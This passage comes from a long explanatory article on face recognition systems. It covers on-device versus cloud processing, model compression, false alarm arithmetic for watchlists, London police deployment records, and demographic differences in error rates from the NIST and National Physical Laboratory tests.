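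Sending data to the cloud lengthened the total delay by only about 25 percent in this system, while Zhou and Keoh's cloud version was 80 times slower than their local one. The difference lies in the local hardware. In this system, the slowest stage was the transfer between two boards that could have stood side by side, so it was already slow without the cloud. The camera board processed about 13 pictures a minute from a stored set of 3,000, while the cameras in Ilford saw about 51 faces a minute.

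The test pictures were generated images of people who do not exist. None of them could have a true match in a gallery of celebrities, yet Rekognition gave a famous name to 99 of 158, a false positive identification rate of 63 percent. Violettas and Mamatas suspect that fluctuating confidence scores were the cause and recommend adjusting the threshold, so the figure reflects their setup more than the best the service can do. It still shows a risk of searching a second gallery when the first finds no match, since a stranger whom the local server correctly fails to recognise can then be misidentified. Violettas and Mamatas did not measure energy, and they give no error rate for the local comparison.

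The tiers also protect some people's privacy more than others'. The faces of people in the local gallery, who presumably know about it, can stay in the building. The system uploads all other faces, including those of couriers and passers-by who never chose to take part.

### Fitting the network onto a small chip

A camera that computes templates itself needs a network small enough to fit on it. TransFace-L, one of the larger research networks, has 272 million parameters, which take up 1.1 GB when stored as four-byte numbers. When Setyawan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to run it on an iPhone 15 Pro in *FaceLiVTv2*, the phone ran out of memory. The local server in TriCloudEdge has at most 32 MB of permanent storage.

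One remedy is a network with fewer weights. In an ordinary layer, each filter examines a 3-by-3 patch in every channel, or grid of intermediate numbers. With 128 channels going in and 128 coming out, the layer needs 9 × 128 × 128 = 147,456 weights. A depthwise separable layer first filters each channel on its own and then mixes the channels point by point. It needs 9 × 128 + 128 × 128 = 17,536 weights, about an eighth as many. MobileFaceNet and many later face networks for phones use such layers. Engineers may also remove layers and neurons until accuracy starts to fall. *IoT-MFaceNet* (Mohammad, Jarullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trimmed this way for a Raspberry Pi and reports up to 99.976 percent accuracy. However, the system only had to distinguish members of a small known group, so the figure doesn't show how it would handle a stranger.

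Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. The review *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) gives the usual loss as

L = L_CE + λ L_KD

The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises differences from the teacher's output, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The teacher's output contains more information than a name because it also indicates which other people a face resembles and how closely. *PocketNet* (2021) used a teacher with 55.5 million settings, which accepted 96.08 percent of genuine pairs on IJB-C, a hard benchmark of photographs and video frames. Its smallest student had 0.92 million settings and accepted 91.62 percent in Setyawan and colleagues' comparison.

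Quantisation keeps the network's structure but stores each weight less precisely, typically in one byte instead of four. One byte can hold 256 different values. If a layer's weights range from −1 to 1, the steps between those values are about 0.008 wide, and any weight closer to zero than half a step becomes zero. A channel whose weights are all that small stops working. This can be a problem for lean architectures, because the channels of a depthwise layer may differ in scale by orders of magnitude. The accuracy of *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), a compact network that identifies trees by their bark, fell from 95.91 to 84.27 percent after conversion to 8 bits, and the paper attributes the drop largely to such layers.

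Other networks lose little accuracy when converted. The review cites a leaf-disease classifier that went from 98.53 to 97.46 percent. In Zhou and Keoh's tests on faces, MobileNet, which is built from depthwise layers, scored 93 percent before conversion and 94 after it, while two much larger networks dropped from 91 to 72. The type of network doesn't seem to reliably predict the loss, so a manufacturer has to test the converted file that it will install.

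Setyawan and colleagues provide the most useful recent comparison of how much accuracy is lost with smaller architectures. It covers several networks trained on the same 17 million images. FaceLiVTv2 is their own design. The IJB-C column shows the share of genuine pairs rejected at a false match rate of one in 10,000.

| Network | Settings (millions) | Wrong on LFW | Wrong on frontal vs profile pairs | Rejected on IJB-C | Time on iPhone 15 Pro |
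|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFace-L | 271.6 | 0.15% | 0.63% | 2.15% | out of memory |
| ResNet50 with ArcFace | 43.6 | 0.22% | 1.23% | 3.19% | 3.76 ms |
| FaceLiVTv2-L | 8.5 | 0.20% | 1.74% | 3.41% | 0.71 ms |
| FaceLiVTv2-S | 4.6 | 0.22% | 2.53% | 4.01% | 0.54 ms |

A network one thirty-second the size of the largest loses a twentieth of a percentage point of accuracy on the easy pairs of LFW, but its rejections rise by more than half on IJB-C, and its errors nearly triple on faces in profile. Very small faces are harder still. On TinyFace, a set of low-resolution pictures, FaceLiVTv2-L ranked the right person first in 49.5 percent of searches, compared with 61.2 percent for a ResNet50 and 70.4 percent for a network designed to handle changes in resolution. These networks were trained differently, so size doesn't explain the whole gap. The loss for some groups of people can also be larger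 than the average.

Face recognition loses more accuracy on the smallest processors. *HyperCam* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) identified faces on a low-power microcontroller with at most 63 KB of program memory. It took under 0.3 seconds and was right 72.79 percent of the time. A microcontroller of that class is still far less accurate than a door lock would need, although a current phone can run a very good face network in under a millisecond.

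### Why companies still use the cloud

Given these results, a manufacturer of new mains-powered cameras could reasonably run face recognition on the device, as Google does with its newer Nest models. Ring uses the cloud instead, which shows that some companies give more weight to other considerations, several of them practical.

Cameras stay installed for years, so a company that wants to offer recognition to existing customers has to work with the chips it has already sold. A server can recognise faces for cameras that can't do it themselves. Violettas and Mamatas note that the smallest devices rarely receive updates and may restrict updating over the network, whereas cloud operators update constantly. In Zhou and Keoh's local system, a person had to rerun the training for new visitors and install the result on the device. Template-based systems avoid this retraining, but replacing an old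 neural network still means replacing every template it has made. If face crops or video are stored on a server, the company can replace the network and its templates overnight.

Gallery size matters only for some operators. Templates for 50 profiles, Ring's limit, would take up about 100 KB, which almost any camera could hold. Templates for the 12 million people in Grother's gallery would need about 25 GB. The Ilford watchlist, at 34 MB, would fit easily on a phone. For a retailer with hundreds of shops, keeping every copy of the list the same is harder than storing it.

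Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer the cloud. Servers have monthly costs, which gives a company grounds to charge a monthly fee, and it can switch off a cloud feature when a customer stops paying. It could also charge a subscription for software that runs on the device, so this makes the cloud more a preference than a necessity. Keeping the pictures also lets the company use them to test and improve its networks, if its terms and the law allow that.

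If a camera does all its processing locally, the manufacturer cannot see visitors' faces, nor can anyone obtain them by breaking into its servers or serving it with a legal order. But the camera still computes a template of a courier's face, compares it with the gallery and may store it under a name the courier never gave. The courier may also find it harder to have the template deleted, because the manufacturer has no copy and only the householder can delete it.

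## Accuracy on real cameras and the number of false alarms

Moving the recognition software between a server and the camera does not improve the images it has to work with. The low error rates in border and mugshot tests come from pictures taken for identification, with the person standing still and facing the lens. A camera over a door or a street records people as they pass, whichever way they are facing.

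### Outside the capture envelope

Grother's capture envelope limits head pose to about 5 degrees of turn or nod. It also sets limits on light, expression, resolution, blur, compression, lens distortion, eye closure and occlusion (anything that covers part of the face).

A mounted camera tends to break several of these limits at once, and fixing one problem often makes another worse. Suppose an installer puts a street camera 3.5 metres up, out of reach, and faces pass below at 1.6 metres. The image is 1,920 pixels wide and the lens has a 60-degree field of view.

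| Distance to the person | Downward angle to the face | Width of the face |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 21° | about 50 pixels |
| 10 m | 11° | about 25 pixels |
| 22 m | 5° | about 11 pixels |

The downward angle to a face comes within 5 degrees only when the person is so far away that the face is small and blurred in the image. A narrower lens would enlarge the face but cover less of the street. A doorbell camera sits at chest height, so it views faces from below. If it is mounted at 1.2 metres, the face of a visitor 1.8 metres away is about 12 degrees above it.

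There is a similar trade-off between light and motion blur. Someone who crosses the frame at walking pace moves nearly 5 centimetres during an exposure of 1/30 of a second, about a third of the width of a face. An exposure of 1/250 of a second cuts the movement to about half a centimetre but lets in only an eighth of the light, which makes it a poor choice after dark. Low sun behind a visitor leaves the face in shadow. Video compression then discards fine detail, and a face 25 pixels wide has little detail to lose. Hats, scarves and other pedestrians can also cover part of the face.

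Searches that succeed outside the envelope, like Grother's with his own photographs, often use pictures that exceed only one of its limits. ROC points out that the mugshots behind its 95 percent figure for matching profiles are a constrained case. The head is turned, but the lighting and distance are still controlled.

Critics have faulted NIST for testing on images that are too ideal. NIST concedes that its images do not cover every kind of defect and that poor photographs raise the miss rate. It rejects the idea that false matches occur only in poor photographs, because it has found many false matches among well-controlled portraits.

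### Poor pictures that match the wrong person

Poor images can cause false matches as well as misses. In his June 2026 talk, Grother gave an example in which an algorithm returns a high score when comparing a face image of 32 by 24 pixels with a 142 by 142 pixel image of somebody else. At a given threshold, the false match rate (FMR) is higher than normal for such tiny images. Both the FMR and the false non-match rate also rise as the head turns away.

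The small size of the image is a likely explanation, though not an established one. A 32-by-24 image has 768 pixels, while a network like ArcFace expects 112 by 112, or 12,544. Software has to fill in the other 94 percent by interpolation. The network then produces a template however little detail of the person remains, and two such templates may be similar mainly because both images are blurred.

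Grother advises keeping anomalous pictures away from the network. An operator can do that by setting a minimum face size or quality score, but the system will then miss any sought person whose face never gets large enough. Without such a filter, the false match rate on the camera's pictures may be higher than the rate measured on portraits.

### Faces that have aged

The gallery photo can also reduce accuracy, because the person ages after it is taken. A gap of twelve years makes almost no difference to the accuracy of the best algorithms when they compare mugshots of adults, but it matters more for teenagers.

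Grother reports a test with 3.8 million searches of a gallery of 1.6 million people, balanced by sex and age group. The photographs showed travellers arriving by air. The algorithm was a February 2024 entry from Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to police. It missed 15.5 percent of females and 22.3 percent of males who had enrolled as young teenagers ten years earlier. It did best with people who were between 30 and 60 when they enrolled. Men were generally easier to recognise than women, except in the teenage years. Grother adds that some algorithms do much better, so these rates apply only to this one. In a similar test of a Panasonic algorithm, misses rose only slowly between ten and fifteen years after enrolment, which suggests that most of the loss of accuracy comes early, while the face is still growing.

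These were border photographs of people who had reason to cooperate. Matching is harder when a street camera films a man of 24 from a bad angle and the police photograph shows him at 14. An old picture in a household's gallery, such as one of the neighbours' son, causes the same ageing problem on a smaller scale.

### From one comparison to a whole gallery

Even with good pictures, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) depends on the size of the gallery as well as on the FMR. The formula used earlier for the Ilford watchlist follows from the chance that no comparison goes wrong. When the system compares a stranger with N people, each comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all N avoid one is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case somebody in the gallery matches, so

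FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

Multiplying out the power gives

FPIR = N × FMR − ½ × N × (N − 1) × FMR² + …

When N × FMR is small, the later terms are tiny and FPIR is about N × FMR, so a gallery with ten times as many people produces about ten times as many false alarms. The approximation is still reasonably close when N × FMR is somewhat larger. With 20,000 entries and an FMR of one in 100,000, it gives 0.20, and the exact formula gives 0.18.

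Real comparisons are not independent, but N × FMR is still a useful upper limit on the chance of at least one false match, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their separate chances. The limit holds if the search consists of N ordinary comparisons and the FMR was measured on similar people and pictures.

NIST illustrates the arithmetic with a casino that keeps a gallery of 500 known cheats and runs its system at a false match rate of one in a million. Each honest visitor has a chance of 500 × 0.000001, or one in 2,000, of matching a cheat. With 10,000 visitors a day, the casino can expect five false alarms. That is few enough for staff to manage, and they could check each one by taking more photographs or looking at the visitor's car and companions.

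Some search algorithms do not follow the formula, and their FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. Some developers achieve this by adjusting each score based on all the others. In NIST's invented example, the best of thirteen scores rises from 9.81 to 10, while the second falls from 6.63 to 5.03. A gallery entry has to stand out from the rest to keep a high score, so a stranger who vaguely resembles many people is less likely to set off an alarm. Other developers arrange the templates in a graph or an index and never compare the probe with every entry.

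In these products, a score no longer depends on two faces alone. This makes the score harder to interpret, and it means a buyer can't calculate the number of false alarms from a 1:1 test. NIST recommends testing searches separately. Deleting one person from such a structure also may not be simple.

### A doorbell and a high street

Two invented cases apply the formula to ordinary use. In the first, a doorbell has 50 faces in its gallery and an FMR of one in 100,000, and 40 strangers pass or call each day.

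FPIR = 50 × 0.00001 = 0.0005, or one stranger in 2,000

False alarms per day = 40 × 0.0005 = 0.02

The doorbell gives a stranger the wrong name about once in 50 days, which most owners would probably consider accurate. Across a million homes with the same settings, doorbells would misname about 20,000 people a day.

The errors would affect some people more than others. A courier who looks like the owner's brother may be misidentified as him at every delivery, while most couriers are never misidentified. Relatives are at particular risk. Apple warns that false matches on its phones are more likely for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13, and many people in a doorbell's gallery have relatives who could be mistaken for them.

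In the second case, a street camera searches for 10,000 people on a watchlist at an FMR of one in a million, a tenth of the doorbell's rate. In one day 100,000 people pass, and 20 of them are on the list. The system flags 18 of the 20.

FPIR = 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01, or one stranger in 100

False alarms = about 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000

Share of alerts that are right = 18 / (18 + 1,000) = 1.8 percent

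The system flags 90 percent of the sought people and 1 percent of everyone else. Because there are 5,000 other people for each sought person, more than 98 percent of its alerts are wrong. An officer who stopped everyone the system flagged would stop about 55 innocent people for each sought person stopped.

A stricter threshold changes these results a lot. In the table, the false alarms are calculated from the formula, but the numbers of sought people found are made up to illustrate a plausible drop.

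| FMR at the threshold | False alarms | Sought people found | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 18 of 20 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 17 of 20 | 15% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 16 of 20 | 62% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 14 of 20 | 93% |

In this example, the stricter threshold causes the system to miss four more sought people but eliminates 999 false alarms. The trade-off on real cameras depends on the images. If faces are clear, a stricter threshold loses few sought people, but if they are small and turned away, the same change could lose most of the 20.

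Operators often take the threshold from the developer, who may have set it by testing on a different population. NIST suggests that operators test their own systems, including by running large batches of searches offline, because a few days of live use produce too few errors to estimate the error rate. Some operators choose the threshold based on how many alerts their staff can check.

### The record on London's streets

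The Metropolitan Police use live face recognition on a large enough scale to compare the results with the formula. Metropolitan Police figures for 2026 list each session up to 16 October, with a threshold of 0.64 throughout and watchlists of roughly 15,000 to 19,000 people. The sessions total about 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts and 17 false alerts. These totals are approximate because the force estimates the number of faces and a few rows do not add up. For example, the log for a session in Catford on 10 September lists 13 alerts, but counts 13 as true and one as false.

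At an FMR of one in a million, crowds of that size would have set off about 82,000 false alarms. Getting only 17 would require an FMR of around one in five billion, which is about 5,000 times stricter than both the worked example and the strictest setting in NIST's usual 1:1 tests.

The formula therefore gives the strictness a street system needs to avoid thousands of false alarms, but does not predict that every system will produce them. The obvious way to avoid them is to set a high threshold, though the search algorithm may also be one whose false alarms do not increase with the size of the gallery. The log can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because the watchlists were all of similar size. Face images too poor to score highly against anyone may also inflate the count of faces seen, and the same pedestrian may be counted several times.

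The good result does not include a count of misses, which are more common with a strict threshold. The log also classes about 50 alerts as true but "unconfirmed". If all of them were mistakes, false alerts would rise from 17 to about 66, still only 2.3 percent of all alerts.

Smaller forces have reported no false alerts. Sussex Police described their system as "100 percent" accurate after 180,000 faces and 61 alerts, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. At London's error rate, a crowd of that size would produce no false alert about half the time, so the Sussex figures are not evidence that its system is more accurate. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) also shows no false alerts in six sessions between 12 December and 9 January, but these covered only about 116,000 faces,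 too few to show that its system is more accurate than London's.

London's record also does not apply to private operators with different cameras and lists. NIST gives Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, as its example of false positives in practice. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, found that Rite Aid's system had produced thousands of false positives.

### Errors per face and errors per alert

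The Metropolitan Police calculate the "False Alert Rate" in their log by dividing the number of false alerts by the number of faces scanned. On 9 January in Croydon, cameras scanned 7,720 faces and set off nine alerts, one of them false. The logged rate was therefore 0.01 percent, although one in nine of the people the system picked out that day was the wrong person.

(Rates this small invite slips. For a session in Uxbridge on 1 October, with one false alert among 12,308 faces, the log gives 0.00008 percent. The correct figure is 0.008 percent. Somebody seems to have added a percent sign to the plain fraction.)

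Both ways of counting false alarms are legitimate, but they are useful to different people. For a shopper who is on no watchlist, the relevant figure is the rate per face, which is the chance that the camera will flag them by mistake. An officer who has just received an alert, or the person that officer is about to stop, needs the rate per alert, which is the chance that the alert is wrong.

A face recognition system can raise very few false alarms relative to the number of faces it scans, even when all its alerts are wrong. The British Transport Police, who cover the railways, tried live face recognition at busy London stations in 2026. By June, their cameras had scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was wrong, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a notice from Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the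 technology.

| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False per face | False per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London streets, January to October 2026 | 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | 1 in 274,000 | 1 in 169 |
| Croydon, 9 January 2026 | 7,720 | 9 | 1 | 1 in 7,720 | 1 in 9 |
| London stations, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 330,000 or rarer | 1 in 1 |

The stations had no more false alerts per face than the streets, but none of their alerts was correct. The street cameras produced about 62 true alerts per 100,000 faces, and at that rate the stations should have produced some 200. Either far fewer people on the railway's watchlist passed the cameras, perhaps because the list was much shorter, or the cameras missed them. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by late September the trial had covered more than 500,000 faces and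 cost £320,000, and had still produced only one false match and no direct arrests.

A low false alarm rate per face does not show whether the system finds anybody, because a camera that never raised an alert would have a rate of zero.

Police statements usually give false alerts as a rate per face or as a count alongside the total number of faces. In *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* (2026), the Metropolitan Police reported 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in the previous year. The force's annual report of October 2025, which covers September 2024 to September 2025, gives a false alert rate of 0.0003 percent, also for more than three million faces. In *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the force attributed 962 arrests to the deployments in that period.

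Eight of the ten false alerts behind that rate were of Black people, according to the annual report, as covered in BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force called this "a very small sample size" and said the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether eight out of ten is surprising depends on the share of passers-by who were Black. Suppose everyone ran the same risk of a false alert. If half of the passers-by were Black, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people about 5 percent of the time, which is borderline by the usual standard. If a quarter were Black, this would happen about once in 2,400 times. The force's conclusion is therefore hard to defend unless roughly half of the faces scanned belonged to Black people. Ten errors are too few to measure the size of any difference in risk.

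## Differences in error rates between populations

Laboratory tests can produce far more errors to analyse than the ten false alerts on London's streets. According to the Federation of American Scientists' policy report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, NIST uses more than a million pairs of images of the same person to measure misses, and more than a billion pairs of different people to measure false matches. NIST calls a difference in an error rate between groups defined by sex, age or origin a "demographic differential". It prefers this term to "bias", which has other meanings in statistics and engineering.

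### Why misses and false matches have different causes

Poor photography is a frequent cause of misses, and it can affect some groups more than others. According to NIST, a camera may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera fixed at one height films very tall and very short people at a steeper angle.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs from US government files. In mugshots, which police take with equipment standardised to suit people of all races, the algorithms were least likely to miss a match between two photographs of the same person when that person was white or African American. In border photographs, which often fall short of the same standards, they generally missed matches more often for people born in Africa and the Caribbean than for others. The comparison is not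 exact, because African Americans and travellers born in Africa are different populations, but it suggests that the camera caused part of the difference in error rates.

False match rates differ between groups even when every picture is a well-lit portrait. If a group was scarce in the training data, the network may give two strangers from that group a slightly higher similarity score than two strangers from another group. This shifts the whole range of scores up, so more of them cross the threshold for a match.

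A small shift is enough to produce a large difference, because a threshold lies far out in the tail of the scores. Suppose that the scores between strangers in group A follow a bell curve, and that those in group B follow the same curve moved up by one standard deviation. These are the resulting false match rates (FMR) at three thresholds:

| FMR in group A | FMR in group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
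| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 55 | 18 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,800 | 55 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 75,000 | 134 |

A stricter threshold reduces false matches for both groups but increases the ratio between their false match rates. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists distinguishes the absolute difference between two error rates from their ratio. If a system makes one error per billion comparisons for one group and two per billion for another, the twofold ratio hardly matters.

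Systems normally apply one threshold to everybody, since they cannot adjust it to the person in the picture. Grother and colleagues criticised academic studies that hold the false match rate constant across groups and compare only the misses. Such studies in effect give each group its own threshold, which hides the difference in false matches.

At the same threshold, a face recognition system can produce more false matches but fewer misses for one group than for another. This happens when the first group's similarity scores are higher both between pictures of different people and between pictures of the same person.

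### NIST's one-to-one results

In the 2019 tests, false match rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. With good portraits, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans, but several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. False matches were also more common among women than men, and among children and old people than middle-aged adults. In American mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates.

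NIST has continued these tests with newer algorithms. To measure false matches, it compares portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 groups. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000, and then calculates the FMR for each group.

The Federation of American Scientists examined the results from March 2025 and found that the most accurate algorithm had an error rate of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65, a 358-fold difference before rounding. Among the ten most accurate algorithms, the error rate for West Africans was on average about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. The rate was 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged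 20 to 35.

NIST reports a similar range for an algorithm from Innovatrics. The algorithm's error rate was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

The most extreme ratios are the least certain. NIST has fewer pictures of people in narrow groups, and dividing one noisy estimate by another adds to the noise. Countries may also use different cameras, and a photograph filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. Region of birth is only a stand-in for ethnicity, and NIST chose countries with little recent migration from other continents, so its groups don't closely resemble the mixed population of London or New York. Still, higher rates for women and for West Africans appear across so many algorithms that chance or a few mislabelled files can't plausibly explain them.

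### A search test with eight groups

For searches, NIST runs a separate test. Its gallery contains 727,975 border photographs of 349,746 adults. The probes are 858,098 better photographs, taken in visa-style conditions at application offices, of 654,431 people. Some of these people are in the gallery and others are not. NIST divides both sets by sex and four regions of birth, but the groups in the gallery differ greatly in size:

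| Region of birth | Women in gallery | Men in gallery |
|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 94,115 | 61,147 |
| South Asia | 63,412 | 64,094 |
| Eastern Europe | 27,994 | 17,188 |
| West Africa | 10,675 | 12,163 |

Each algorithm's threshold gives a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.002 for Eastern European women, or one wrong result in 500 searches.

At that threshold, one algorithm's FPIR for East Asian women was about 200 times its rate for Eastern European women, so about 40 percent of searches for East Asian women who were not enrolled returned a wrong person. Its rate for West African women was about 19 times the rate for Eastern European women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women, or at most about six wrong results in 1,000 searches. Two systems with the same rate for Eastern European women can therefore have very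 different rates for other groups.

NIST warns against applying these factors to other galleries. Compared with Eastern European women, the gallery in this test contained more than three times as many East Asian women and fewer than half as many West African women. A woman from a larger group has more people she could be mistaken for. Dividing each FPIR by the size of the group lowers the factor for East Asian women from 200 to about 60 and raises the factor for West African women from 19 to about 50. So the algorithm was roughly as bad at telling apart two West African women as two East Asian women, and most of the tenfold difference between the groups came from the makeup of the gallery.

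NIST makes a similar correction to calculate what it calls an implied false match rate (FMR). With one algorithm, the implied rate for West African women is about 60 times that for European women and 125 times that for European men. With another algorithm, the rate for West African women is only about 4 times that for European women.

### Who is searched and who is on file

The earlier formula for a search used one FMR for everybody. With several groups, a calculation needs to know how often each group matches each of the others. For a person from group i, who is not in the gallery, the approximate relation is

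FPIRᵢ = FMRᵢ₁ × n₁ + FMRᵢ₂ × n₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of people from group 1 in the gallery, and FMRᵢ₁ is the rate at which people from group i falsely match people from group 1. These rates form a table, or matrix, with a row for each group of people searched and a column for each group on file. To predict the number of false positives, an operator multiplies each group's FPIR by the number of searches for that group and adds the results:

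number of false positives = people searched × matrix of false match rates × people in the gallery

NIST illustrates this with an invented gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. In the example, women never falsely match men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People in the gallery | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| FMR within the group | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Approximate FPIR | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| False positives in 1,000 searches | 200 | 8 |

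Women make up a fifth of the gallery and half of the searches, but 96 percent of the false positives. If the operator instead searched for 100 women and 1,900 men, the system would produce about 20 false positives for women and 15 for men, so women would account for 5 percent of the searches and more than half of the false positives.

Assuming that people never match someone from another group is a simplification. In NIST's tests, people rarely match someone from another region, which NIST attributes to choosing regions that are far apart. Matches across groups are probably more common in a city where many people have ancestors from several continents. The method also fails for search products that do not compare the probe image with each gallery entry separately.

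These calculations give the number of errors but not who is harmed by them. At a watchlist camera, a false match usually harms the passer-by whom the system mistakes for someone on the list. When police search a gallery for the face of an unknown thief, a false match does not harm the thief but may make an innocent person in the gallery a suspect. When an airline checks passengers by face, much of the harm falls on the airline itself, since a false match can let a stowaway on board.

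### Gender Shades and the dispute over Rekognition

Public concern about these differences grew in 2018, partly because of two tests that people often confuse. One of them, *Gender Shades*, a study led by Joy Buolamwini, examined commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software did much worse with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The most quoted figure was an error rate of nearly 35 percent, according to *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, in which the Security Industry Association, a trade body, replies to such criticism.

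*Gender Shades* tested gender classification, not identification. A gender classifier sorts single pictures into categories without comparing templates, so software could misclassify a woman as a man and still recognise her in every photograph. The study was nonetheless influential, and Grother and colleagues ran their 2019 tests partly to find out whether recognition had comparable problems.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested identification by using Amazon's Rekognition to search for members of Congress in a gallery of mugshots. The service wrongly matched 28 members to other people, and a disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour.

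Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80 percent. Amazon considered this suitable for finding celebrities on social media, but its instructions recommended 99 percent for police work. It added that a gallery with many people of colour would produce more false matches for legislators of colour. The ACLU replied that the default setting was dangerous because Amazon gave users too little guidance.

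Both sides were partly right. A higher threshold lowers every rate in the matrix, and the make-up of the gallery changes how often each rate applies, so the ACLU's count isn't enough to determine how much of the imbalance came from the algorithm and how much from the gallery. But a customer who keeps the default threshold gets the errors the ACLU found, regardless of how the service performs at a threshold of 99 percent.

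### Tests of British police algorithms

British police search the Police National Database by face about 25,000 times a month, comparing pictures from security cameras, phones, social media and doorbells with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory tested the software behind these searches, version 5.5 of a product from the German company Cognitec.

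The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. It searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs, with about 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women and men). With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Differences between groups appeared when the laboratory applied a threshold and searched for people who were not in the gallery.

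| Group | False positives at 0.70 | False positives at 0.80 | False positives at 0.85 | Enrolled people found at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

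At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black women was about 100 times that for white women. Chance would very rarely produce a gap this large, but the factor of 100 is imprecise because the figure for white women seems to rest on a single false match. At 0.70, where both groups had many errors, the factor was about 5. The rate at 0.80 also varied by age. It was 5.2 percent for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 percent for those over 41.

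Higher scores could explain why Asian people had more false positives than white people and were also easier to find. They do not fully explain the results for Black women, who had far more false positives than white women but were slightly harder to find.

The laboratory then calculated how often people from each group would wrongly rank first if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, white men would account for 69 percent of searches but 29 percent of the wrong top candidates. Asian men would account for 7 percent of searches and 27 percent of wrong top candidates, and Black women for 1 percent of searches and 9 percent of wrong top candidates. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than the algorithm. Its figures also show how much the algorithm adds to the differences between groups. The result for Black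 women is probably exaggerated, because the test gallery had equal numbers from each group and Black women are a small share of the people police arrest.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) acknowledged that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The ministry had bought a replacement, and it asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Police leaders reissued training that tells officers to check every result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had learned of the problem only the week before, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

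Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs had known of the laboratory's findings for more than a year, since September 2024. The chiefs ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. They reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of losing leads.

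That fall in leads does not show how many real suspects the police lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut false positives from 2.7 to 0.2 percent but lowered the share of enrolled people found only from 99.0 to 97.4 percent. Many of the lost leads may therefore have pointed to innocent people. But the volunteers' photographs were sharp, and at the higher threshold the system would be more likely to miss the true match for a blurred still from a shop camera.

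The Home Office refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use, but according to its summary, the chance of finding an enrolled person at the operational setting is more than 99 percent. The laboratory's results suggest that this setting is a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women was 9.9 percent or more. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test gallery, so each probe has many more chances to match the wrong person.

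The replacement, made by the French company Idemia, did much better. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), it ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. Any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on the software's scale produced no misses and no false positives for any group. Outside that range, measured error rates differed between groups. At a looser threshold, 9.1 percent of searches for Black women and 3.2 percent for white women produced false positives, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. At a much stricter threshold, the system found 97.4 percent of Asian people, 95.2 percent of white people and 92.5 percent of Black people.

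This result is encouraging, but it depends on the same 401 people and the same clear photographs. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, with about ten pictures each. Even if all those searches had been independent, finding no errors in about 600 of them would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.5 percent. The gap between the scores of matching and non-matching people could also close in a gallery of 19 million. The Home Office says it will base the settings on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and monitor the system in use.

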